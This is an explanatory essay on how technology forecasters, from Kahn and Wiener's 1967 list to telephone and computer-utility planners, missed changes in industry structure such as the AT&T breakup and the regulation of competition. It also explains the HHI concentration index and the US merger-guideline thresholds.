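# Why technology forecasts miss shifts in industry structure and antitrust

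## What technology forecasts cover, and what industry structure means

Technology forecasters predict what a technology will do, what it will cost and how people will use it by a given date. In telecommunications, computing and the internet, they have done this fairly well by the standards of the field. They have done less well at predicting what would happen to the companies involved, and have often failed to say which would merge, come under regulation, lose a market to a newcomer or be broken up after a lawsuit. This matters now because governments and investors consult forecasts about how many companies will supply the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and who will control them.

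In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony J. Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed one hundred technical innovations to expect by 2000. They published the list that year in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and in their book *The Year 2000*. Item 71 was cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, local and worldwide, by satellite, laser and "light pipes", which engineers now call optical fibre. It came true. The item described roughly what the network of 2000 would carry, but not who would own it. In 1967 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned the local companies that served most telephones in the United States, made their equipment and ran the long-distance lines between them. In 1984 it gave up the local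 companies to settle a federal antitrust suit.

Technology forecasts normally leave out industry structure. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a "machine, material, technique, or process", a definition that doesn't mention firms, owners or laws. The field's standard methods were developed to forecast the same things. One is the Delphi study, in which experts give forecasts anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In an early Delphi study, which the RAND Corporation reported in 1964, researchers asked participants to name scientific breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Some methodologists wanted forecasts to cover more. Joseph Martino, whose definition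 the Council adapted, later urged forecasters to include economic, managerial and political dimensions as well.

### Industry structure and antitrust law

Industry structure means how many firms supply a market, how large each is, which stages of production each owns, and who owns and regulates the firms. All of these can change without any change in technology. Two telephone companies can merge and keep using the same switches to carry the same calls. A company can buy its supplier, which economists call vertical integration because one firm then owns several stages of production. A legislature can decide that a market is a natural monopoly, meaning that a single firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could, and give one company the whole market in return for control over its prices. If the legislature later reverses that decision, the structure changes again.

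Antitrust is the law against monopolization, anticompetitive mergers and agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Outside the United States it is usually called competition law. US antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which covers monopolization and restraints of trade, and the Clayton Act of 1914, which covers mergers. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it federally, and states and private companies can also sue.

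A monopolization case is a lawsuit claiming that a firm gained or kept monopoly power by unlawful means. The plaintiff has to show both that the firm holds monopoly power in some market and that it won or protected that power by shutting out rivals. A firm that takes a whole market with a better product, or by luck, has broken no law, so someone can correctly predict that a company will dominate its market without predicting how a court will treat it.

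A government victory doesn't by itself determine the structure of the industry, which also depends on the remedy. A structural remedy is a court order or settlement that splits a firm or makes it sell part of its business. The classic American example is Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court ordered to dissolve into 34 companies in 1911. A conduct remedy leaves the firm whole but forbids or requires certain behaviour, such as making it license its patents or drop contracts that keep customers from buying elsewhere. This doesn't immediately change the number of firms, though the number may grow later if the order lets newcomers in. A forecaster who correctly predicts that the government will sue can therefore still be wrong about whether it will win or whether the company will be broken up.

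### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how concentrated a market is, and the one the American agencies use for mergers, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a share of 100 per cent, so the index has a maximum of 100², or 10,000. Five firms with 20 per cent each give an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, one firm has 40 per cent and three have 20, and the index rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so five firms with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give an index of 4,000, double the figure for five equal firms.

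Under American merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal when the index and its increase exceed certain levels, unless the companies can show otherwise. The 2010 guidelines set those levels at an index above 2,500 after the merger and an increase of more than 200. The December 2023 guidelines lowered the first figure to 1,800, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) reported, and the second to 100, which restored the thresholds used before 2010, according to Winston & Strawn's *Key Antitrust Development FTC and DOJ Issue Final Merger Guidelines*. A merger also triggers the presumption if it would give the combined firm more than 30 per cent of the market and raise the index by more than 100.

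| Market before the merger | HHI before | HHI after two firms merge | Increase | Presumed illegal under 2010 guidelines? | Under 2023 guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms | 2,000 | 2,800 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| Six equal firms | 1,667 | 2,222 | 556 | No | Yes |
| Ten equal firms | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | No | No |

The 2023 thresholds still apply in late 2026, despite a change of administration. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memorandum to his staff, the new FTC chairman, Ferguson (2025), kept them as the framework for review, and he argued in the FTC's announcement that constant turnover of guidelines damages the agencies' credibility. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, describes them as continuing to shape merger review. But they are a statement of enforcement priorities, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) points out that they do not bind even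 the agencies. Judges make the final decision, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the merits of a merger case since 1975. The row for six equal firms is important when reading old forecasts because the same deal, in the same market with the same technology, was presumptively illegal before 2010, was not from 2010 to 2023, and is again now.

The index measures only part of industry structure, and its value depends on where someone draws the boundary of the market. It does not capture vertical integration, so a chip manufacturer could buy a software company without changing the index in either market. A court could also make a large change in ownership by splitting a national monopolist into regional ones, and the index for local service would stay at 10,000 in every town.

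### How well the technology forecasts did

The best-known attempt to score a body of technology forecasts used Kahn and Wiener's list. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields, some with industrial and some with academic backgrounds, to judge each of the hundred items independently on a five-point scale. The scale ran from 1, "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to 5, "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright averaged the eight scores and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

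About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, lists the best- and worst-rated. The four best were item 71, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many applications of lasers. The worst were human hibernation for short and long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

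Albright's explanation is that in 1967 the technologies underlying computing and communication were already on long, steady trends of rising capability and falling cost. A forecaster could extend those trends and ask what people would do with the result. Nuclear excavation and hibernation had no similar trends to extend. Falling costs in computing and communication also made it cheaper to experiment, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept costs falling.

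The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, went through the same list without a panel and reached much the same verdict, that it was good on electronics but poor on transport, energy and daily life. He also faulted Kahn and Wiener for missing miniaturisation and for expecting terminals attached to a giant central computer, when people in fact got their own machines. This is a little unfair, because although item 75 is shared computers that homes and businesses would use on a metered basis, item 84 is home computers and item 81 includes two-way pocket phones. But the list includes no forecast of whether shared or owned machines would win, which had large consequences for the companies selling them.

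The 80 per cent rate is less impressive than it sounds, for several reasons. Kahn and Wiener expected to do better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations would arrive before 2000. Muehlhauser, after weighing gentler readings, concludes that they were hugely overconfident about the list as a whole. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each item was, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 80 per cent came from insight and how much any well-informed engineer would have predicted. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are also so loosely worded that the judges disagreed widely about them. In a later review for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser found only a few systematic scorings of long-range forecasts, including Albright's, and judged that all had many limitations.

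Other futurists have scored much lower, at least under strict grading. Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about technology, graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to check. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly so, a rate of 86 per cent. Luu's 7 per cent came from the same list that Diamandis cited. Luu found better forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 per cent, but he chose them from memory and says that this may have biased the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Much of a forecaster's score appears to depend on who grades it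 and on which questions the forecaster chose to answer.

Two broader studies fit Albright's account reasonably well. Fye (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods and short horizons did best. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from experts, mainly on political and economic events. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, they were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock's questions depended on what governments and other institutions would do, so answering them is more like predicting a breakup or a merger than predicting the price of a transistor.

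### What the 1967 list asked

None of the hundred items concerns a firm, an owner or a regulator. They don't cover how many companies would supply a product, whether a public or private body would run it, or what the law would allow. A few come close: item 29 is the centralisation of personal and business records in high-speed data processors, item 57 is automated universal credit and banking systems, and item 75, the metered shared computer, at least implies a supplier that charges for use. Kahn and Wiener called items 26 to 50 "controversial" and thought that many people would want government to restrain some of them. They gave excessive private power over individuals as one of the worries, but did not say who would hold that power.

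Kahn and Wiener built what they called a "surprise-free" projection, the one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility, by extending thirteen long-run trends such as urbanisation, rising affluence and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They said that this ruled out war, revolution, famine, depression, a revival of fascism and Chinese growth of 10 per cent a year, which is roughly the rate China later reached. They also said that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three years passed without many surprises. Neither their trends nor their listed surprises included changes in company ownership, competition law or the regulation of industries, so existing arrangements carried over into the projection. The Hudson Institute, in an outline of a later projection for 1975 to 2000, described its surprise-free baseline as "largely business-as-usual".

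Outside the list, they did make one forecast about companies. They expected the United States to be a "postindustrial" society by 2000, in which business firms would no longer be the major source of innovation. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the Academy's Commission on the Year 2000, wrote in the same issue of Daedalus that innovation was moving from industrial corporations to universities and research organisations. In computing, this was half right at best. The protocols of the internet and the World Wide Web came from publicly funded research, while the microprocessor and the mass-market personal computer came from companies. But the forecast was about business as a whole relative to universities and government, not about whether any industry would have one large firm or fifty small ones.

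### Missing forecasts and wrong ones

Kahn and Wiener were therefore not wrong about AT&T, because they offered no forecast of what would become of it. A forecast of industry structure is wrong if someone made a dated statement about the number, size, ownership or regulation of firms and events contradicted it. It is missing if the forecaster discussed the technology but not those matters. A wrong forecast is evidence of how well people can predict structure when they try, while a missing one shows only that they did not try, perhaps because nobody asked them or because they sensibly thought the question unanswerable. A history that counts missing forecasts as wrong ones will make structure look harder to predict than the evidence warrants.

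Hit rates like Albright's cannot show what kind of forecast is missing, because they count only the predictions that forecasters chose to write down. Fred Iklé, another contributor to the 1967 issue, had already argued that the choice of subject hardly matters in a guessing game, where what counts is who turns out to be right, but is "enormously important" when a prediction is supposed to guide action. Kahn and Wiener's work on communications was a success if judged by whether its predictions came true, but it would have fallen short for a telephone regulator in 1967 who wanted to know what to prepare for.

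Some forecasts fall between the two, because a statement about technology can contain an assumption about industry structure. Bell expected a national "computer-utility" system, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. He regarded its structure as open, since a few pages earlier he had listed whether to create such a utility "as a single system" among the decisions that would shape the next century. His forecast can sound like a prediction of one national supplier, but it should not be judged as one. Conditional forecasts need the same care. If an analyst writes that prices will fall once a court opens a market to competitors, and no court does, the analyst was neither right nor wrong about prices and made no forecast about the court.

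## The telephone network and the breakup of the Bell System, 1967 to 1984

The Bell System consisted of AT&T and its subsidiaries, including the equipment maker Western Electric and the research arm Bell Laboratories. AT&T was by many measures the largest company in the world. At the end of 1983, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985), it had $150 billion in assets, more than General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined, and nearly a million employees. It gave up about three-quarters of those assets on January 1, 1984.

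AT&T's monopoly came partly from engineering but more from policy. After the original telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies opened, and by 1907 they had nearly 3 million telephones to Bell's 3.1 million. Theodore Vail, who took over AT&T that year, believed that the telephone was a natural monopoly. He bought independent companies where he could and refused to connect the others to Bell's lines. Under pressure from the attorney general, AT&T promised in 1913 to connect the independents and to stop buying them without federal approval. Regulators gradually came to accept one telephone company in each town in exchange for control over its prices. By the late 1960s this arrangement was about fifty years old, and most people forecasting the network's future took it for granted.

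### What engineers and planners expected

Engineers in the late 1960s expected telephone networks to become digital and to carry data and pictures as well as speech. One of the fullest plans came from Britain, where the Post Office ran the telephone system as a state monopoly. In 1967 its chief systems designer, Roy Harris, proposed a single computerised network in *Telecommunications System of the Future*, with services from videophones to remote computing. In *Computing the Long Range*, a history of the Post Office's planners, Ward quotes another of them, J. S. Whyte, who in 1969 described a person who rarely needed to leave home because screens and dials brought him his education, business, shopping and entertainment. Whyte thought this a "bleak mechanistic prospect", but it was a very good forecast of what people would be able to do over a network.

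American forecasters had similar ideas about data. Paul Baran was one of the inventors of packet switching, the method the internet now uses to cut data into small blocks and route each one separately. In 1971 he brought a project to the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation he had helped to found. The project covered what the institute's members then called "broadband telecommunication and information services". The resulting report included a handbook of forecasts, and the institute's *Forecasting the Internet*, a tribute published after Baran's death, presents it as an early forecast of the internet.

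Picture calls were the conspicuous failure. AT&T launched its Picturephone in 1964, and few customers wanted it. The British planners studied this and concluded that the public was not ready yet. In 1969 they wrote that future demand for their own version, Viewphone, was "virtually certain", citing rising incomes and advancing technology. From 1972 they tested it on a link between their London headquarters and a research station. By 1976 users were reporting that seeing each other did not improve communication, that many calls were out of focus, and that they had mostly used the screen to show each other documents. The planners had correctly predicted that the network could carry pictures but misjudged whether people would pay for them.

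Walter Baer of RAND was more cautious. In *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, Baer (1978) wrote that any attempt to predict the technology of 1990 was "doomed to failure", but he still made several useful predictions. He reasoned that a new telecommunications technology typically took twenty years or more to go from first commercial use to saturation, so whatever would matter in the 1980s was already working in a laboratory or an experimental system, where a forecaster could examine it. On this basis he singled out satellites, optical fibre, digital switching, mobile communications and, above all, cheap microprocessors. He expected microprocessors to spread into telephones, cars and washing machines and to end the dominance of the central computer.

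Baer was less accurate on numbers. He put the microprocessor of the late 1980s at about 100,000 components, but Intel's 486, released in 1989, had about 1.2 million. He also expected newer kinds of memory, such as magnetic bubbles, to displace spinning discs in many applications, and they did not. Still, someone who planned around his chapter would have been well prepared for the equipment of 1984.

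The same reader would have learned little about who would own that equipment. Baer said he was leaving regulation and policy, despite their importance, to other chapters of the book containing his paper. That was a reasonable division of labour, so his paper shouldn't be counted as a wrong forecast of ownership. Still, when he published, the government had been suing to break up AT&T for four years. He also said that the pace at which electronic switching, satellites and digital lines had spread depended less on technical readiness than on compatibility with the existing network, capital, depreciation policies and regulation. Ownership affects most of these, so a change of owner could make even a purely technical forecast wrong.

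### What economists expected of competition

Some economists did write about industry structure at the time. Leland Johnson, also at RAND, addressed it at the American Economic Association's 1969 meeting. In *Technological Advance and Market Structure in Domestic Telecommunications*, Johnson (1970) suggested that the boundary between monopoly and competition might reasonably run between switched and unswitched services, as a presidential task force had proposed. Ordinary telephone calls are a switched service, because exchanges connect any customer to any other. A private line that permanently joins fixed points, such as two offices of one company, is unswitched. The telephone company would keep its monopoly on switched services, while anyone could compete to provide private lines.

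AT&T's standard objection was that newcomers would practise "cream skimming", taking the most profitable customers and leaving it with the expensive ones. Johnson answered that this could affect only 15 per cent of the Bell System's activities. He also insisted that competitors be able to connect to telephone lines. His paper was mainly policy advice, but the 15 per cent figure assumed that competition would stay within the limits he drew, and those limits held for less than a decade.

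In a later paper, *Domestic common carriers and the Communications Act of 1934*, Johnson (1977) named optical fibre and electronic messages among the problems to come, and judged it premature to amend the law for developments twenty or thirty years away. Within seven years, antitrust law had completely changed the industry's structure, without Congress passing a new communications act.

The economist Stanley Besen came closer in *Deregulating Telecommunications*, a paper he gave in December 1977 and turned into an article the following year. He observed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, had been lowering barriers to entry with almost total support from the courts. He expected companies to keep entering the industry and regulators to keep managing the competition. This was a good forecast of industry structure, since more companies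 did enter and regulation outlasted the breakup. But a forecast of more entry isn't enough to predict what will happen to the incumbent, which can lose customers to new companies for decades without being split up.

Expert opinion was also changing quickly. The economist Noll later recalled that within a few years the question of whether the industry should be a regulated monopoly had been more or less settled in favour of competition. He said the remaining doubters were the military, state regulators and "some die-hard engineers". Surveys of experts in 1970 and the early 1980s might therefore have produced opposite answers about industry structure but similar forecasts of the technology.

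### How competitors got in

Competition arrived through a series of fairly narrow legal decisions. The first concerned what customers could attach to a telephone. AT&T had forbidden the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, and the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. It lost the Hush-A-Phone dispute in 1957 and the Carterfone dispute in 1968. After the Carterfone decision, other manufacturers could sell equipment that connected to Bell's network, and the FCC later set up a registration system that let them do so on equal terms.

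Data traffic led to a separate dispute. History of Computer Communications recounts that in 1965 the Bunker-Ramo Corporation wanted to sell stockbrokers a service that would let branch offices send each other quotations and messages through central computers. AT&T and Western Union refused to lease it the lines, arguing that the service would make Bunker-Ramo a message carrier subject to regulation. The engineers correctly forecast that data traffic would grow, but their forecasts didn't settle whether computer companies would be allowed to sell such a service or only telephone companies would.

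The most important entrant was Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI). The Cambridge-MIT Institute's *Dynamic Issues in Natural Monopoly Regulation*, a set of lecture slides, dates its entry from an application in 1963 to an appeals court ruling in 1978. MCI first applied to build a microwave link for private lines between Chicago and St Louis, a service on the competitive side of the boundary that Johnson later endorsed. It then started selling Execunet, which let customers dial ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC tried to stop this, but the appeals court overruled the FCC and opened switched long-distance service to competition.

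Even so, MCI, AT&T's largest competitor, had won less than 5 per cent of the long-distance market before the breakup. Its chairman, William McGowan, gave two reasons in *Policy Directions for the Future* (McGowan, Sikes and Nelson). MCI's calls had to start and finish on local lines that AT&T owned, and its connections were not as good as AT&T's own. Investors were also unwilling to finance a national network for a company that depended on its main rival to reach its customers. In equipment, McGowan said that the Bell System closed 80 per cent of the market to outsiders by buying from Western Electric. As a competitor, he had reason to emphasise these obstacles, but MCI's market share alone makes it doubtful that entry would have transformed the industry by the mid-1980s without some change in who owned the local lines.

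### The suit and the settlement

In November 1974, the Department of Justice filed a suit accusing AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories of conspiring to monopolize telecommunications. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T planned to challenge the legality of the suit, delay it and ask Congress for help. The company argued that the government had approved its structure in an earlier settlement and that the issues fell under the FCC's jurisdiction.

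A forecast based on precedent in 1974 would probably have favoured AT&T. The 1913 dispute had ended with AT&T promising to behave better and selling a stake in Western Union, the telegraph company. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. Seven years later it settled for a conduct remedy that let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and government work. Most observers thought AT&T had won. Public opinion also gave little sign that the new case would end differently. Alvin von Auw, a retired AT&T vice-president quoted in American Heritage, maintained that agitation against concentrated economic power was at its lowest for decades when the company gave in.

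The case moved slowly under its first judge, Joseph Waddy. When he fell ill in 1978, it passed to Harold Greene, who had just joined the court and pushed it to trial in 1981. That year the new Reagan administration put William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Baxter's theory was that the local network was a natural monopoly, while long-distance service and equipment could be competitive. A company that owned both could give its rivals poor connections, or load the costs of its competitive businesses onto local customers, who had no other provider. Regulators had tried to prevent this and failed. If the local companies belonged to someone else, they would have no long-distance or equipment business to favour. *The Fall of the Bell System* says the breakup was meant to remove both the incentive and the opportunity for such cross-subsidies.

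In 1989 Baxter and AT&T's former chairman, Charles Brown, discussed the settlement before an audience, and Greene answered written questions (Baxter, Brown and colleagues, *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*). Baxter recalled that in April 1981 AT&T's general counsel asked him whether there was any basis for a settlement. Baxter replied that the company could spin off all its local operating companies. The lawyer laughed and said he would not even mention it to his management.

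By December AT&T had changed its mind. In September Greene had refused to dismiss the case and explained at length how strong the government's evidence looked so far. History of Computer Communications reports that Congress was working on legislation that AT&T thought might be worse than Baxter's offer. The trial was due to resume in January. Baxter went on holiday, partly to show that he was in no hurry, and the two sides finished the agreement by telephone in three or four days. They announced it on 8 January 1982, the same day Baxter dropped the government's case against IBM.

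AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies but kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. Under the decree, the local companies had to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal to AT&T's. They could not make equipment, sell information services or carry calls beyond local areas that the decree would define. The decree also lifted the 1956 restrictions that had kept AT&T out of the computer business.

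Greene approved the decree in August 1982 after a public review and some changes. He let the local companies sell telephones and publish the Yellow Pages, and temporarily barred AT&T from electronic publishing. On 1 January 1984 the 22 local companies began operating as seven regional ones, most of which later merged with each other. AT&T drew up the reorganisation itself, including the number of regional companies. Baxter preferred this because he thought AT&T's managers would do it far better than a court could.

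### How contingent the outcome was

The settlement depended more on Baxter's own views than on his office's. He wanted AT&T to give up all of its local companies, while an earlier draft decree he had seen in January 1981 would have taken only some. The heads of the Commerce and Defense departments opposed his efforts. Brown said that Baxter was the only person in the federal government who could sign an agreement and ensure that it held. With a different official in that post, AT&T would quite likely have obtained a milder settlement or no settlement at all.

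Brown could have continued to fight the case, but he called the breakup "the least worst" of his alternatives. Both he and Baxter doubted that a court would have ordered the same thing. Baxter guessed that Greene, after a verdict for the government, would have broken up Western Electric in a "ceremonial" way and taken away "a few sacrificial operating companies here and there". Brown had also expected to lose Western Electric, perhaps in several pieces, and said that he did not want lawyers to reorganise the largest company in the world. If they were right, a government victory at trial would have left AT&T with most of its local telephone business but without its factories, nearly the reverse of what happened.

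Both men were recalling events seven years later and guessing what Judge Greene would have done. Greene said he did not know whether he would have found for the government, or what remedy he would have chosen. In McGowan and colleagues, McGowan thought the two men had overlooked another motive. Private companies were also suing AT&T, and he believed the danger a guilty verdict would pose in those cases was a key factor in the decision to settle.

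Greene had less freedom than his reputation suggests. Once the two sides agreed, he could reject the decree only for strong and obvious reasons. About 125 outside parties took part in the review, including about half the states and most of AT&T's main competitors, and none opposed the decree's principles. Greene probably contributed more through his September 1981 opinion, which showed AT&T how its case was going. He wrote it because AT&T's lawyers had repeatedly asked him where the company stood.

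George Bolling, an army colonel who studied the breakup for the National Defense University, saw much less contingency. Bolling (1983), in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*, called the changes in the industry "the inevitable consequences of technological progress". The history partly supports this view, since microwave radio and cheap electronics had made it practical for newcomers to build long-distance lines and sell equipment, and by 1978 the courts were letting them. Baxter thought the inevitability argument was too strong in theory but about right in practice, because a regulated monopoly would always be tempted to obstruct its rivals. One could have predicted from this that conflict over access to local lines would grow, but several structures could have resolved it. Congress might have set rules for a subsidiary, the FCC might have enforced equal access, or a court might have made AT&T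 give up Western Electric. Bolling warned, with the breakup months away, that Congress could still delay or alter it.

The people who designed the settlement did not forecast its effects especially well. Baxter expected regulators to free AT&T quickly once it had lost its local lines, and he expected the court to withdraw. Instead the FCC kept regulating AT&T, and Greene spent years ruling on requests to relax the decree. Baxter told Geller and Besen in 1989 that he would have been "horrified" had he foreseen this. The regional companies began attacking the restrictions on their business almost immediately, which surprised Baxter, Brown and Greene. Greene had assumed that managers who had spent their careers in the Bell System would remain loyal to it.

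Brown did much better on prices, correctly predicting that local rates would rise by 8 to 10 per cent a year for four or five years while long-distance rates fell sharply. A member of the audience who had gone back through the press clippings said that nobody else had been as accurate. Brown explained that he knew how much long-distance revenue had been subsidising local service, and that he believed regulators could withdraw the subsidy gradually. But his forecast assumed the breakup and he could work it out from known costs, which made it a different kind of task from predicting in 1975 that there would be a breakup.

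### Toffler's report

The futurist Alvin Toffler is the person most often said to have foreseen the breakup. He gave the Bell System a report on its future in 1972, two years before the government sued, and his admirers credit him with urging the company to break itself up. He later based his book *The Adaptive Corporation* (Toffler, 1985) on the report.

Even if his admirers' account is right, Toffler was giving AT&T advice. Telling a company that it would be better off in pieces is different from predicting that the Justice Department will sue, that the case will settle, and that the company will give up its local networks but keep its factories. If managers had taken the advice, those predictions would have been unnecessary. Toffler also wrote for a client and published in the year after the breakup, when every reader knew the outcome and would notice the passages closest to it. He deserves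 credit for raising the question of structure with AT&T when forecasters of the network mostly ignored it, but this is weaker than a dated public forecast and it would be a mistake to score it as one.

### Mobile telephones and the two-licence rule

Mobile telephones appear to offer the opposite case, in which a bad technology forecast changed the structure of an industry, but the evidence is anecdotal. Business writers often say that in about 1980 consultants told AT&T to expect some 900,000 mobile subscribers in the United States by 2000. The actual number was roughly 109 million. In many versions of the story, the forecast led AT&T to dismiss the business and give it up. The story usually circulates without the consultants' report, so it is unclear what prices they assumed or whether AT&T's managers acted on the forecast.

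The rule that allocated the licences is better documented. The FCC allowed two cellular licences in each local market, a limit Baxter called "one of the silliest things we ever did", and reserved one for the local telephone company. When AT&T gave up its local companies, the licences reserved for them went to the new regional companies. A higher forecast might have made AT&T bargain harder to keep the licences, but the regional companies got their place in the mobile business because the FCC had tied a licence to ownership of the local wires. They then bought many of the other licences in each other's territories. McGowan saw this as an effort to keep cellular from competing with local service.

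By 1989 the disagreement about mobile technology had extended to whether local telephone service would remain a monopoly. When a questioner asked Brown whether digital cellular service might challenge the local companies in ten years, he could see no significant way for anyone to compete with them on a large scale by then. McGowan agreed that no technology in sight would displace the local monopoly, although he named cellular radio and cable television as the only potential competitors. Baxter thought that cellular had "a very important future" as competition for the local line. All three knew the industry well, and their views on the monopoly depended largely on what they thought a radio telephone would be able to do.

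### Britain's Post Office planners

Britain had much the same telephone technology as the United States, but its network belonged to a state monopoly, the Post Office. The Post Office set up its long-range planning department in 1966, on the advice of the management consultants McKinsey. Harris said that the department's main purpose was "to invent the future, not to predict it", and the Post Office's monopoly gave it some power to do this. Ward shows that the Post Office wanted a future in which it remained a monopoly. Its engineer-in-chief, James Merriman, had worried since at least 1967 that separate packet-switched networks would take data traffic away from telephone lines. The Post Office's plan for one integrated network was partly a defence against such networks.

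The department's best-known computer model served the same purpose. Whyte built it to calculate the cost over thirty years of replacing old electromechanical exchanges at different speeds. Replacement paid off under every strategy he tested, and faster replacement did better. But he had given the hypothetical new exchange the same price and capacity that one manufacturer, the American-owned STC, had quoted for its TXE4. In 1971 the Post Office board approved the purchase. Two British suppliers, GEC and Plessey, complained that the planners had overlooked their exchange and excluded them from the model. Whyte gave the official reviewers written accounts of how the model worked but did not let them run it. The Treasury approved the purchase with the proviso "unless we have been seriously misled". Since the Post Office was the only buyer, a forecast that it would install TXE4 exchanges was largely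 a statement of its own intentions.

The planners' interests widened after 1974, when an energy crisis and government price controls had upset their projections. Of the 37 reports they wrote before that year, 32 dealt with telecommunications technology. Afterwards, about 40 per cent of their reviews were economic or social forecasts. In 1976 the department hired David Probert, a Cambridge researcher, to model the whole telephone business, as the government grew more likely to separate it from the post. His first model, delivered in 1977, let managers change up to ten assumptions and see the effects on as many as 180 variables, including finances, staff and equipment. In 1979 he added a module to simulate shocks such as a recession.

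Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election on a manifesto that promised competition in the national monopolies, and in 1980 the government announced that the telephone company's monopoly would end the following year. In response, Probert developed his next model, which divided demand for terminals, connections and services between the company and its competitors. He finished it in 1981 and declared that "competition and diversity are ideas of the future". Managers used the model in seminars and drop-in clinics, more to learn how a market worked than to make decisions. Meanwhile, some of the company's engineers were refusing to connect competitors' lines.

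The planners therefore did not model competition until ministers had decided whether to allow it. They could have done so in 1970, when they already had a computer, a thirty-year horizon and a worrying example in packet switching. But they worked for a monopoly that intended to remain one, and its managers had little reason to ask for such a model earlier. Ward finds it unclear whether even the broader forecasts of the mid-1970s influenced policy much.

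Britain separated its telephone business from the Post Office in 1981 as British Telecom, and the government sold a majority of it to private investors in 1984, the year AT&T gave up its local companies. The government kept British Telecom's local and long-distance service together, so most people in Britain still had one company for both. Americans now had seven large regional telephone companies and a separate long-distance company, even though engineers in the two countries had forecast similar networks and were installing similar equipment.

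## The computer utility and the case against IBM, 1961 to 1982

While telephone engineers planned networks that could carry data, many computer scientists expected computing itself to become a service like the telephone. They called it the computer utility. Customers would use simple terminals to reach a few very large computers over wires, and would pay for the computing they used as they paid for electricity. The name also suggested an industry structure, because most electricity and telephone companies in the 1960s were regulated monopolies.

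The computer utility depended on time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. This works because people at keyboards spend most of their time thinking and typing. *The MAC System* (Fano, 1964) described an experimental utility at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could serve 24 people at once. It included a record of a session in which Fano spent about an hour at the terminal writing, correcting and running a program to find prime numbers, and used 1.3 minutes of computer time.

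### Forecasts of technology and ownership

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at MIT, presented the idea in a 1961 lecture for the institute's centennial. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes him as saying that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used but could use all the programming languages of a very large system, and some might sell services to others. This is a good description of how businesses rent computing today.

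McCarthy said much less about ownership. Many of his listeners in 1961 would have thought of AT&T when he mentioned the telephone system, but he did not say in this passage how many suppliers he expected or whether a regulator would set their prices. He also made the forecast conditional on the success of the kind of computer he advocated.

*The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), an article in *The Atlantic*, described credit cards that a shop's terminal would check against a central account, an automated stock exchange, and shopping by catalogue from home. Martin Greenberger, who taught industrial management at MIT, thought that by 2000 interactive computing over a network might be as common as telephone service was in 1964. He was somewhat early, since only a little more than half of American households owned a computer that year.

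Greenberger asked whether the industry would consist of one integrated company like AT&T or many separate ones like Boston Gas, and whether the suppliers would make their own equipment. He reasoned that electricity companies were public utilities because their equipment was expensive and duplicate lines would be wasteful. Computer utilities could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the case for regulating them. But they would also need enormous programs to run their systems, and he thought the waste of several companies writing these separately might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly". He weighed this against the stimulus of competition. If the industry stayed private, he expected "one or two firms of giant proportions" to dominate it. His candidates included communications companies, computer companies and large users of computers.

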